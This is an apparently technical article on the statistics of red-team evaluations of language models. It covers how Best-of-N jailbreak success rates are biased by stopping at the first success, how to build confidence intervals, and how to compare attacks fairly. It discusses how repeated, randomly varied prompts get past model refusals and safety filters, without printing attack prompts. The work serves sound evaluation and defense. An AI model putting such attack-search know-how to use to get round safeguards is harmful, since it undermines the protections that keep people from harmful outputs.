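By attempt 399, only three of the five runs had succeeded, but the resampled curve is at 80%, with an error bar of one percentage point. Nearly every simulated trajectory includes request D's success by then, because it has used all but one of the attempts in D's record. From attempt 400, the error bar is exactly zero.

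With any data set, all 100 trajectories reach the same value at the cap, because each has used every attempt in every record by then. A fixed-length record would have the same problem at k = n, which is why Efron's bootstrap draws with replacement.

An error bar of zero leaves out two sources of uncertainty, one of which is the choice of requests. Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 10,000 attempts. If their 159 requests were a random sample from a larger collection, that figure would have a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points.

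The other source of variation is chance differences between runs. A request with a per-attempt success rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of at least one success within 10,000 attempts, so a second run on the same request could easily turn out differently. Reshuffling the first run cannot reproduce that variation, because every reshuffled trajectory ends with the same successes and failures.

When k is far below the length of a fixed record, the standard deviation across trajectories approximates how much the result of a new k-attempt test on the same requests would vary. Even then, it doesn't measure the precision of the estimate, which is what most readers will want to know. The estimate uses the whole record, so it can be much more precise than the result of one new test, provided the requests are the only ones of interest.

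### Attempts in batches of 60

Schaeffer and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the Best-of-N paper, reanalyzed the data and reported that the attempts came in batches of 60. Batching could reduce the bias considerably if the log kept every verdict in the last batch, because it would then include some attempts made after the first success. If the log was cut at the first success, batching would not affect the bias.

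The effect of keeping the whole batch can be worked out at k = 1, where the resampled estimate is the number of successes divided by the length of the record. Let Q = (1 − p)^60 be the chance that a batch contains no success. A run reaches its jth batch with probability Q^(j−1). That batch contains 60p successes on average and brings the record to 60j attempts, so it adds p/j to the estimate. With no cap, the expected estimate is

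p × (1 + Q/2 + Q²/3 + …) = −p ln(1 − Q)/Q

The first batch contributes exactly p, the correct value, and the later batches add only bias. The table shows the ratio of the average estimate to p.

| True rate (p) | Record ends at the first success | Record keeps the whole last batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.001 | 6.9 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 times | 5.1 times |

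Batching nearly removes the bias for requests that usually yield a success within the first 60 attempts. For rare successes, it lowers the multiple by only about ln 60, or 4.1, so a large error remains. The problem also occurs when k is greater than 1. With p = 0.001 and k = 60, the true chance of success is 6%, but the resampled estimate averages about 18%.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the stopping rule as a second-order correction that does not change their theorems or the figures in their main text. Their theorems concern how success rates behave when difficulty varies across requests, regardless of how the data were collected. But the correction is not small when reading a success rate off the left side of the curve. They suspect that the stopping rule explains why their two methods of estimating the curve's steepness agreed less well on the Best-of-N data than on data with 10,000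 independent attempts per problem. They suggest a statistical model that counts failures before a success and allows for the cap.

### What a published curve can still reveal

The bias in the published Best-of-N curves cannot be computed without the logs, because it depends on when each run stopped and what was logged from the last batch. Hughes and colleagues also used extra stopping criteria to guard against false positives from the judge, and they reclassified some successes after human review.

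A rough idea of its possible size is available, though, because the resampled curve has a useful property when each record ends exactly at its first success. Call the resampled curve B(k) and the observed curve F(k). One more attempt raises the resampled curve by 1/T for every run that has yet to succeed but eventually does, averaged over all requests. The excess of B(k) over F(k) is k times the same quantity, so

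F(k) = B(k) − k × [B(k + 1) − B(k)]

In the five-run data, the resampled curve is at 65% after 100 attempts and 65.05% after 101. Subtracting a correction of 100 × 0.05 = 5 points gives the observed 60%. On a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis, the correction is roughly how much the curve rises each time the number of attempts, k, grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). A steep resampled curve on such a graph therefore indicates a large bias.

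The reported rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000, an average of 8 points for each e-fold increase in attempts. If the slope at 100 attempts was close to that average and each record ended at its first success, the observed curve would have been near 33% there instead of 41%. The gap would be smaller if the records included complete final batches, and larger if the slope at 100 attempts was steeper.

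Other figures in the paper may have the same bias. The first section reported that 53% to 71% of the successes on Claude and GPT models came within 100 attempts. The lower figure matches the ratio of 41% to 78%, so it probably comes from the resampled curve. With 33% in place of 41%, the share would be about 42%. The paper's forecasts also start from resampled curves.

Hughes and colleagues also compared randomly varied prompts with 500 plain repetitions of each request. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the varied prompts had a success rate of 24% at 500 attempts, 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition. The plain test ended at 500 attempts, where resampling causes no bias. If the 24% came from the runs with a cap of 10,000, where the success rate later reached 50%, the same rough correction would lower it by about 9 points and reduce the ratio from 3.5 to a little over 2. On GPT-4o, the reported ratio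 was 22, too large for any plausible correction to eliminate the difference. The finding that varied prompts work better seems reliable, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

The rates at the cap are unaffected, because the resampled and observed curves meet there.

### Continuing past the first success

The simplest remedy is to make a fixed number of attempts on every request, even after one succeeds. Chen and colleagues' estimator then applies at every k up to that number. Zhang and colleagues did this, with 10,000 judged attempts for each combination they tested. On one model, nearly every request had yielded a success by attempt 100, which left little room to compare defenses, but they could use the same data to examine smaller budgets.

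They also report the expected position of the first success if the attempts came in random order, which is (n + 1)/(c + 1) for a record with n attempts and c successes. For three successes in ten attempts, it is 2.75. This formula is also valid only for a fixed-length record. For a run that stopped at its first success, on attempt T, it gives (T + 1)/2, roughly half the number of attempts the attack took.

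Running a fixed number of attempts, rather than stopping at the first success, adds attempts mainly on easy requests. An attack that works half the time succeeds after two attempts on average, so a fixed 100 attempts is fifty times as many. A request that never yields a success uses the full budget under either design.

A mixed design needs far fewer attempts. The tester makes the first 100 attempts on every request regardless of the results, then continues only with requests that have had no success, stopping each at its first success or at the cap. For k up to 100, the tester applies the estimator of Chen and colleagues to the first 100 attempts. For larger k, the tester uses the observed success curve. The two methods agree at k = 100, where both give the share of requests with at least one success in the first 100 attempts. The five-run test would need 1,700 attempts instead of 5,000,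 only 238 more than the original log contains, and the tester would estimate each request's single-attempt rate from 100 attempts instead of one.

The tester must analyze the two parts separately. Request D's record would contain 400 attempts, but its length would depend on where the success came, so applying the estimator to all 400 would bring back the original bias.

Such a design can be inexpensive. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of their attack on GPT-4o at $9, with up to 100 attempts per request. It succeeded on half of the requests, so the other half used all 100 attempts. Even if the $9 assumes that runs stop at their first success, continuing every run to 100 attempts would at most double the cost.

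If the target is still available and unchanged, a tester can repair part of a stopped log by making a fixed number of new attempts, say 100, on each request that yielded a success. When attempts are independent and succeed at a constant rate, the tester can estimate the per-attempt rate from the new attempts alone, because their number was fixed in advance. Counting requests that never yielded a success as zero makes the average slightly too low, but with a cap of 1,000 attempts per request the bias is less than 0.04 percentage points.

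This calculation must exclude the original success, because that success is why the request received new attempts. The new attempts must also use fresh prompts, since resending the successful prompt would instead measure how often that prompt succeeds again.

### Checking that the attempts differ

Running a fixed number of attempts is of little use if they are copies of one another. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own tests, where one attack sent the same prompt every time. The target model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words) was zero, and its random seed was fixed. The hundred attempts on each request therefore differed only through small numerical variations in the software that served the model. They were effectively a single attempt, although each response looked normal on inspection.

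The problem affected 6 of the 18 combinations in that round of testing and others in three earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 for both of their attacks, to keep the comparison fair, and repeated the whole set of tests.

Duplicate attempts in the log make the estimated chance of success within k attempts too low on average for any k above 1. Suppose a tester makes ten different attempts, one of which succeeds, and the log contains ten copies of each. With ten successes in 100 logged attempts, the estimator gives a 67% chance of success within ten. The correct estimate from this record is 100%, because the ten real attempts included a success. The estimator falls short because ten attempts drawn from the log usually include copies of each other. At k = 1 there is no bias, but the estimate appears to rest on 100 attempts when it rests on ten.

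As a check, Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, then reporting the median over requests. After the repair, this figure was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests.

A low value can have a harmless cause. A filter that blocks a prompt may return the same fixed refusal every time, and a model that refuses consistently may use nearly the same words. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low value as a warning, not as grounds for rejecting the data. In one set of tests, the value fell to 0.79 because the defense pushed the model toward a standard refusal.

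Repeating an attempt can add little information when a separate safety classifier screens the prompt. Zhang and colleagues sent one fixed prompt per request through such a classifier 100 times. It blocked every attempt on 86 requests, let every attempt through on 10, and gave mixed results on four. For the 96 requests with consistent results, the first attempt was enough to tell what the classifier would do on the other 99, although the model behind it could still vary its answers to the prompts that got through.

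A high value is weaker evidence than it looks, because two responses that differ by a single word count as distinct. Counting distinct prompts has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of varying prompts, each with a median of 100 distinct versions per request. One filter let at least one attempt through on 93 requests with the first method and 67 with the second. With another filter, the counts were 53 and 86. The same number of distinct prompts can therefore amount to a larger or smaller search, depending on which differences the filter responds to.

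## Confidence intervals from whole runs, and comparisons between attacks

A tester can estimate the uncertainty in a success curve by resampling whole runs, so that each run keeps its actual stopping time. The spread of the results shows how much the curve depends on which requests and runs happened to be in the log. Reshuffling the attempts inside a stopped run instead would usually move its success earlier, and it couldn't show how a second run might have gone.

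### Redrawing whole requests

For a log of n requests, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n requests from the log at random, with replacement.
2. Take each drawn request's run unchanged, including any run that reached the cap without a success. If a request has several runs, keep them together or draw the same number from them with replacement.
3. Recompute the whole observed success curve from these runs.
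4. Repeat the first three steps about 10,000 times. At each k, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed curves are the ends of a 95% interval.

The procedure assumes that the requests are a random sample from a larger collection and that a run on one request does not affect a run on another. It assumes nothing about the attempts within a run, which can depend on each other in any way.

In the five-run data, four runs succeeded by the cap of 1,000 attempts, so each draw has an 80% chance of picking a success. At most one draw is a success in 0.7% of resamples, and at most two are in 5.8%, so the 2.5th percentile is two out of five, or 40%. All five draws are successes in 33% of resamples, so the upper end is 100%. The table lists these intervals beside the exact binomial interval, which contains every success rate at which the observed count or higher, and the observed count or lower,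 each have a probability of at least 2.5%.

| Attempts (k) | Observed success curve | Bootstrap interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% to 80% | 5% to 85% |
| 100 | 60% | 20% to 100% | 15% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 40% to 100% | 28% to 99.5% |

Five requests are too few for the bootstrap. If the true ASR@1,000 were 80%, bootstrap intervals would contain that value in only 67% of five-request tests, mainly because the attack would succeed on all five requests in a third of the tests, producing an interval from 100% to 100%. The exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time at any sample size.

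With one run per request and a single k, the bootstrap has no advantage over a formula. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers it unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. The bootstrap is more useful when requests come in groups or have several runs each, or when the tester wants an interval for a whole curve.

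In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 40 real software vulnerabilities from 25 code repositories, giving each agent up to three attempts per task and stopping at the first success. They reduced each agent's attempts on a task to one result, success or failure within three attempts. For each of 10,000 resamples, they drew 25 repositories with replacement and then drew vulnerabilities within each repository, keeping all the attempts on a vulnerability together. Drawing repositories first allows for the possibility that vulnerabilities in the same repository are similarly hard.

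Dinu and Zeba also resample whole cases, 1,000 times, but each time they recompute the pooled rate of successes per attempt. The resampling is sound, but it only measures the spread of that pooled rate. When searches stop at their first success and requests differ in difficulty, the interval would surround the wrong value for the average per-attempt rate.

The number of resamples matters less than the number of requests. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark for recovering research ideas from bibliographies, resamples whole papers, keeping all of each paper's judged hypotheses together. It cites textbook guidance that about 1,000 resamples are enough for a percentile interval, though analyses often use 2,000. More resamples make the percentiles steadier but add no information about requests outside the log.

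### New requests or the same benchmark

The width of a confidence interval depends on what would change if the experiment were repeated. A repetition could use a new sample of requests or a new set of runs on the same requests. The second kind is relevant to someone who wants to know whether testing on the same benchmark again would give the same score.

*PaintBench* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, states that its intervals show how much an average would change with different problems of the same types. They do not cover a different choice of tasks, because the list of tasks defines the benchmark. A safety test could similarly fix its categories of harm and redraw the requests within each.

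The choice can change the standard error by almost a factor of two. Suppose a tester makes two runs on each of 100 requests. Both runs succeed on 60 requests, only one succeeds on 20, and neither succeeds on the other 20, so the success rate is 70%.

| What the calculation assumes | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two new runs on the same 100 requests | 2.2 |
| 200 independent runs | 3.2 |
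| Two runs on each of 100 new requests | 4.0 |

The first figure comes from the requests whose two runs disagreed. If a run on a request succeeds with probability P, two runs disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), which is twice the variance of one run's result. Since 20% of requests had split results, the average variance within a request is about 0.10, and the standard error over 200 runs is √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points. The third figure is the standard deviation of the 100 request averages divided by √100. Many analysts would calculate the middle figure first, but it doesn't apply to either question.

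For the fixed benchmark, the bootstrap keeps every request and redraws only the runs within each one. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a study of taxation when AI agents act for taxpayers, resamples this way within each experimental condition, drawing two runs in some conditions and eight in others. With m runs, this method gives on average (m − 1)/m of the correct variance, so the standard error is about 29% too small with two runs and 6% too small with eight. Multiplying the standard error by √(m/(m − 1)) corrects this.

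Redrawing runs as well as requests makes the interval for new requests too wide. The averages of the drawn requests already include the variation between runs, so redrawing the runs counts some of it twice. In the example, this raises the standard error from 4.0 to 4.3 points. Keeping each drawn request's original runs together avoids the double counting.

With only one run per request, bootstrapping cannot produce a confidence interval for the fixed benchmark, because every redraw within a request returns the same run. We can only put an upper limit on the variance, which is the binomial value A(1 − A)/n, where A is the success rate and n is the number of requests. The variance would be zero if every request either always or never yielded a success. Hughes and colleagues reported a 78% success rate on 159 requests, so the standard error for a repeat on the same requests could be anywhere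 from zero to about 3.3 percentage points. A second run on each request, or on a random subset, would narrow that range.

### The variance split and the design effect

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let Pᵢ be the chance that one run on request i succeeds within k attempts. With n requests and m runs on each, the variance of the estimated ASR@k is

(V_between + V_within/m) / n

where V_between is the variance of Pᵢ across requests and V_within is the average of Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). More runs per request reduce only the second part. More requests reduce both.

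Miller works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. Running each request five times instead of once would cut the variance by 53%, and no number of runs per request could cut it by more than 67%. Using the extra runs on new requests instead would cut it by 80%.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between requests, V_between/(V_between + V_within). The total is A(1 − A), so the formula becomes

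[A(1 − A)/(nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for nm independent runs. The second, called the design effect, is 1 if runs on the same request are no more alike than runs on different requests, and m if all runs on a request have the same outcome. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

The design effect changes along the success curve. The table uses the mixture from an earlier section, in which half the requests have a per-attempt success rate of 0.5 and half have 0.001. It assumes five runs on each of 1,000 requests.

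| Attempts (k) | ASR@k | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.33 | 2.3 | 2,150 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.98 | 4.9 | 1,020 |
| 100 | 55% | 0.83 | 4.3 | 1,160 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.23 | 1.9 | 2,630 |

By attempt 10, nearly every run on an easy request has succeeded and nearly every run on a hard one has not, so repeating a run on the same request adds almost no information. By attempt 1,000, a run on a hard request could have succeeded or failed, so repeating it is more informative. A design effect calculated at one budget therefore can't be used for another.

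In *The Great Pretender*, a published example with exactly these dimensions, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how much reported success rates vary with random seeds and judge settings. Their attacks included Best-of-N with a cap of 10,000 attempts, and they made five runs per prompt with different seeds. Their appendix gives Wilson intervals based on 5,000 trials (1,000 prompts times 5 seeds). A Wilson interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself. It assumes independent trials, but five runs on one prompt share that prompt's difficulty. Miller warns against this kind of pooling because the resulting standard error does not approach the correct value even in a large test.

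The correct interval would be up to √5 (about 2.2) times as wide, depending on ρ. The number of prompts is also unclear. The main text describes the data as a subset of JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and in one passage attributes a 50-point spread between seeds partly to a "10-prompt evaluation set". The table shows what each reading would imply for an observed rate of 80%.

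| Prompts | If all five seeds are independent | If the five seeds always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.9% to 81.1% | 77.4% to 82.4% |
| 10 | 67% to 89% | 49% to 94% |

The number of prompts matters more here than the treatment of seeds. Monteuuis and colleagues have five complete runs per prompt, so they can estimate the variation both within and between prompts. They could get a better interval by averaging the five results for each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages.

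Requests can also be related, for example when a test contains several wordings of the same request. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. For MGSM, with ten questions per group, the increase implies a ρ of about 0.28. The bootstrap can allow for these groups by redrawing each one whole, as in the BountyBench design.

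### Applying this to a developer's figures

In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, the attack succeeded within 200 attempts in 13 of 40 scenarios. Treating each scenario as one observation gives a 95% Wilson interval of 20% to 48%, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of those that might arise in deployment.

Intervals for per-attempt rates need to account for correlation between attempts on the same scenario. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. A Wilson interval that treats the attempts as independent is 0.3% to 0.9%. Resampling whole scenarios gives 0% to 1.6%, because some resamples miss the vulnerable scenario and others include it three times. The correlation is only about 0.07, but with 200 attempts per scenario the design effect is about 15, so the 2,800 attempts carry less information than 200 independent attempts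 would.

The number of coding scenarios in which an attack on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded rose from 8 to 11 when Anthropic added a safeguard. Even if the eleven included all eight original scenarios, only three scenarios would have changed. If increases and decreases were equally likely, three changes would all go the same way 25% of the time, so this is no real evidence that the safeguard made the model more vulnerable.

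The averages that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported for one and 25 attempts cover only five malicious tasks. Extra attempts measure the agent's behavior on those tasks more precisely, but a claim about other tasks would still be based on a sample of five.

### Intervals near 0% and 100%

Red-team success rates are often close to 0% for a strong safeguard or 100% for a strong attack, and the bootstrap is least reliable near those extremes. If no run succeeded, every resample also contains no successes, so the interval is 0% to 0%. The table compares three 95% intervals for a test of 100 requests with one run each.

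| Successes | Bootstrap | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | 0% to 3% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 5 | 1% to 10% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |

Intervals near 100% mirror those near 0%. For example, when all 100 runs succeed, the exact interval is 96.4% to 100%, while the bootstrap interval is 100% to 100%.

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%. About 90% of tests with 100 requests would then see no success, and in those tests the bootstrap interval would exclude the true rate. Overall, the bootstrap interval would contain the true rate in 9.5% of tests, compared with 90.5% for the Wilson interval and 99.5% for the exact interval. The Wilson interval contains the true rate less than 95% of the time because a single success puts its lower end at 0.18%, above the true rate. The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider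 than necessary. The upper end matters most for a developer's claim that a safeguard holds, and it is almost the same for the Wilson and exact intervals.

In the hardest setting of *BountyBench*, where an agent must find a vulnerability without any hints, two of the eight agents had no successes on the 40 tasks. For those two agents, the bootstrap that Zhang, Ji and colleagues used can only give an interval of 0% to 0%. An exact interval would extend to 8.8%, even if all 40 tasks were independent.

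They also call a success rate significantly above zero only if its bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found two of the 40 vulnerabilities in that setting, but its interval included zero. One genuine success is enough to prove that the rate is above zero. With independent tasks, the bootstrap would need at least four successes out of 40 for its lower end to rise above zero, so this criterion mostly reflects the bootstrap's weakness when rates are near zero.

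Dinu and Zeba warn that such a point interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty, and *Welfare-Opaque Income* notes the same effect in conditions where every run gave the same result. A point interval can also occur at rates other than 0% and 100%. If every request had two runs and exactly one succeeded, resampling requests with their runs kept together would always give 50%.

With several runs per request and at least a few successes, a reasonable approximation is to divide the number of runs by the design effect and use the result as the sample size in the Wilson formula. With no successes, the design effect can't be estimated because the outcomes don't vary, so the cautious choice is to use the number of requests, or of groups of related requests, as the sample size.

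### Comparing two attacks on the same requests

When a tester runs two attacks on the same requests, some requests are likely to be hard for both. Pairing the results by request therefore gives a more precise comparison than treating them as unrelated. In a paired bootstrap, the tester draws requests with replacement, takes both attacks' runs on each drawn request, recomputes both success curves and subtracts one from the other. The tester repeats this many times and uses the percentiles of the differences as the confidence interval.

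The gain from pairing depends on how closely the difficulty of each request matches between the two attacks. If each attack has one run per request, both have the same total variance and the same ρ, and their chances of success correlate at r across requests, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a fraction rρ, or 40% when r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8. Pairing helps little if most of the variation is between runs on the same request. Miller recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever two models answer the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which reduces to the paired test for two.

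Zhang, Ji and colleagues instead call two agents significantly different when their 95% intervals do not overlap, a test they describe as conservative. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 2.8 times the standard error of that difference. If the agents did not really differ, that would happen about 0.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

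The published task results allow a paired analysis. Given up to three attempts to repair each of the 40 vulnerabilities, Claude Code succeeded on 35 and a custom agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 24. Their confidence intervals overlapped slightly, so the difference did not count as significant. But the agents had different results on only 13 vulnerabilities, and Claude Code repaired 12 of those. If each agent were equally likely to be the one that succeeded, a split at least that uneven would occur 0.3% of the time.

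The difference is 27.5 percentage points, with a paired standard error of 8.0 points, compared with 9.5 if we ignore the pairing. Allowing for tasks from the same repository raises the paired standard error to about 8.5, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 44 points. The evidence for a real difference is therefore much better than the overlapping intervals suggest. However, eight agents form 28 pairs, and anyone who tested them all would need a stricter threshold, such as 0.05/28 (about 0.2%), which this result would narrowly miss.

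Correlation within groups of related requests can add uncertainty to a comparison even after pairing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. For nine pairs of models, the median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88 because the groups were so large. For one pair, the design effect was 31.5 because most of the gap between the models came from a few subjects. About 12,000 questions were as informative as roughly 380 independent ones for that pair. Two attacks could differ in the same uneven way if one works mainly on a single category of harm.

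### One budget or the whole curve

The percentile intervals described so far are pointwise, so each has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one particular k, but the chance that all of them do at once is lower. This matters when someone compares two success curves and reports the budget at which one attack has its largest lead.

A whole-curve band has a 95% chance of containing the true curve at every k. To build one from the same resamples, the tester recomputes the curve for each resample and finds its largest gap from the observed curve at any k. The band extends above and below the observed curve by the 95th percentile of these gaps. The same method works for the difference between two curves, but it cannot correct the bootstrap's failures in small samples or near 0% and 100%.

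For a single curve with one run per request, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95% confidence band without resampling. Its half-width is √(ln 40/(2n)), or about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of requests. With 159 requests, the half-width is 10.8 percentage points. A pointwise 95% interval for the same requests extends about 7.8 points either way where the curve is at 50%, and less elsewhere. With five requests, the band's half-width is 61 points, so it rules out very little.

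A tester who chooses k before seeing the results can use the narrower pointwise interval. *Relic* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, names one comparison as primary and gives pointwise intervals for the secondary ones. Its paired bootstrap resamples runs with matching random seeds within fixed combinations of model and workload, so its intervals do not apply to new models or workloads. A red team could similarly declare ASR@100 its main result and present the rest of the curve as descriptive.

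### Equal budgets

A precise interval for the difference between two attacks' success rates is of little use if one attack had more tries than the other. Nguyen and colleagues tested two published attacks, rewriting and DeepInception, on Vicuna with the same 50 requests. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of the requests and DeepInception on 32%, but rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each per request, while DeepInception produced one response.

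They then cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five responses. Rewriting's success rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%, so rewriting went from leading by 32 percentage points to trailing by 50.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. Even without pairing, the 95% interval for the first difference is about 13 to 51 points in favor of rewriting, and the interval for the second is about 33 to 67 points in favor of DeepInception. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance because they did not repeat the complete experiment. They also note that they changed both the number of responses and the structure of the search, so they cannot attribute the reversal to the response limit alone.

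The number of tries could still account for much of the difference. If each search had a 16% chance of success on every request, five independent searches would succeed at least once on 58% of requests, close to the 64% that rewriting achieved with five. For DeepInception, five independent responses, each with a 32% chance of success on every request, would give 85%. The observed 66% is lower, as we would expect if some requests are harder than others.

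Attacks that use the same number of responses can still differ in the money and computing time they require. Rewriting also uses the target model to rephrase requests and check for refusals, and other attacks need gradient calculations or a second language model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating these resources and reporting success at several budgets. When logs end at the first success, two attacks' observed success curves can be compared by number of target queries, up to the smaller cap. Comparing them by money or computing time requires logging those too.

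### When two success rates are comparable

Equal budgets are part of a broader requirement. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates means comparing the unknown quantities those rates estimate, and that the comparison is meaningful when two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two quantities for the claim in question. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported rates measure those quantities. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but does not show that either condition holds.

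To define the quantity, they ask testers to specify a threat model with three parts: what counts as a success, which population of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access to the system. The definition also includes the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results. For the comparison of 392 responses with one, described in the first section, they suggest giving both methods the same number of chances by using 392 of the 500 attack prompts that the older method generated along the way.

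They also test whether an elaborate attack does better than repeating the request. On 160 requests from an earlier benchmark, they sent the original wording to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature and counted a success on 83% of requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the earlier study had reached 88%, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that comparing a many-attempt attack with a one-attempt baseline can make the attack look far more impressive than it is.

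Poorly chosen requests can make a measurement wrong. The same benchmark's 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, yet between 31% and 52% succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Answering an allowed request is not a safety failure. Resampling the requests would repeat this error in every resample.

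The judge can also create a difference where none exists. If a system's true success rate is α, the expected measured rate for a single attempt is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge recognizes 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failures, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

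In a test of 1,000 requests per system, that 14-point gap would be about six times its standard error. More requests would only make the false difference look more certain. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack. They cite a case in which two kinds of judge often mistook a safe response style of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake on other models.

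## Search that learns from earlier attempts

In many automated attacks, the attacking program uses the target's response to each failed attempt to write the next attempt. Each failure changes the chance that the following attempt succeeds, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k and methods that reorder attempts don't apply.

Making a fixed number of attempts works when attempts are independent, but not when the search learns from earlier ones. Suppose a search always fails five times while it explores, then always succeeds. Ten attempts would give five failures followed by five successes. The estimator of Chen and colleagues treats any five of the ten attempts as a possible run. Of the 252 ways to choose them, 251 include a success, so the estimated chance of success within five attempts is 99.6%. The true chance is zero, because the later attempts succeeded only as a result of the earlier failures.

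Rescoring an old log with a different judge causes a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a search stops on a judge's verdict, changing the judge can change the responses it generates. If a stricter judge had rejected the response that the original judge accepted at attempt 20, the search would have continued with attempts that the log does not contain.

### The hazard

The hazard at attempt t, written h(t), is the chance that attempt t succeeds given that every earlier attempt in the run failed. A run is still going after k attempts only if each of them failed in turn, so

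P(T ≤ k) = 1 − [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(k)]

With a constant hazard p, the probability of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table compares a constant hazard with one that rises as the search learns and one that falls as the search gets stuck.

| Attempt | Steady: hazard | Steady: success so far | Learning: hazard | Learning: success so far | Stuck: hazard | Stuck: success so far |
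|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 52% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% | 20% | 32% | 10% | 57% |
| 4 | 20% | 59% | 30% | 52% | 5% | 59% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 40% | 71% | 2% | 60% |

A tester who put the first-attempt rates into the constant-rate formula would predict success within five attempts in 23% of runs for the learning search and 92% for the stuck one. The real figures are 71% and 60%.

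To estimate the hazard at attempt t from a log, the tester takes the runs that reached that attempt and calculates the share that succeeded on it. If every failed run continued to the cap, multiplying these estimates as in the formula reproduces the observed success curve exactly. Kaplan–Meier curves extend the calculation to runs that ended early. With few runs, grouping attempts helps. In the five-run data from the first section, two of the 42 attempts in positions 1 to 10 succeeded (4.8%), compared with one of 220 attempts in positions 11 to 100 (0.45%) and one of 1,200 after that (0.08%).

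A falling hazard can mean that searches are getting stuck, but it can also arise because some requests are harder than others. In the earlier mixture of requests with per-attempt rates of 0.5 and 0.001, the hazard across all runs falls from 25% at the first attempt to 0.2% at the tenth, even though the rate for each request stays constant, because almost all the remaining runs are on hard requests by then. Mixing requests with different constant hazards can only make the overall hazard fall, so a rise is better evidence of learning than a fall is of getting stuck. Separating the two explanations for a fall requires several runs on the same request.

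Some evidence suggests that hazards rise during conversations with language models. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analyzed tests in which up to eight rounds of follow-up prompts pressed a model to abandon a correct answer. In the data used to test a warning system, 88 of 140 conversations ended in a wrong answer, and these failures came in round 5.7 on average. With a constant hazard and the same number of failures, the average would have been about round 3.9. Accumulated pressure could explain the late failures, but so could more persuasive prompts in later rounds.

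Li and colleagues also report that abrupt changes between prompts raised the hazard, while the total change accumulated over a conversation lowered it. They consider the second finding genuine because it appeared in two kinds of statistical model. But one of those models relates survival time to summaries of whole conversations, and conversations that survive longer have more rounds to accumulate change, so the model can show a protective effect where none exists. A tester could make the same mistake by relating stopping times to the number of strategies tried in each run.

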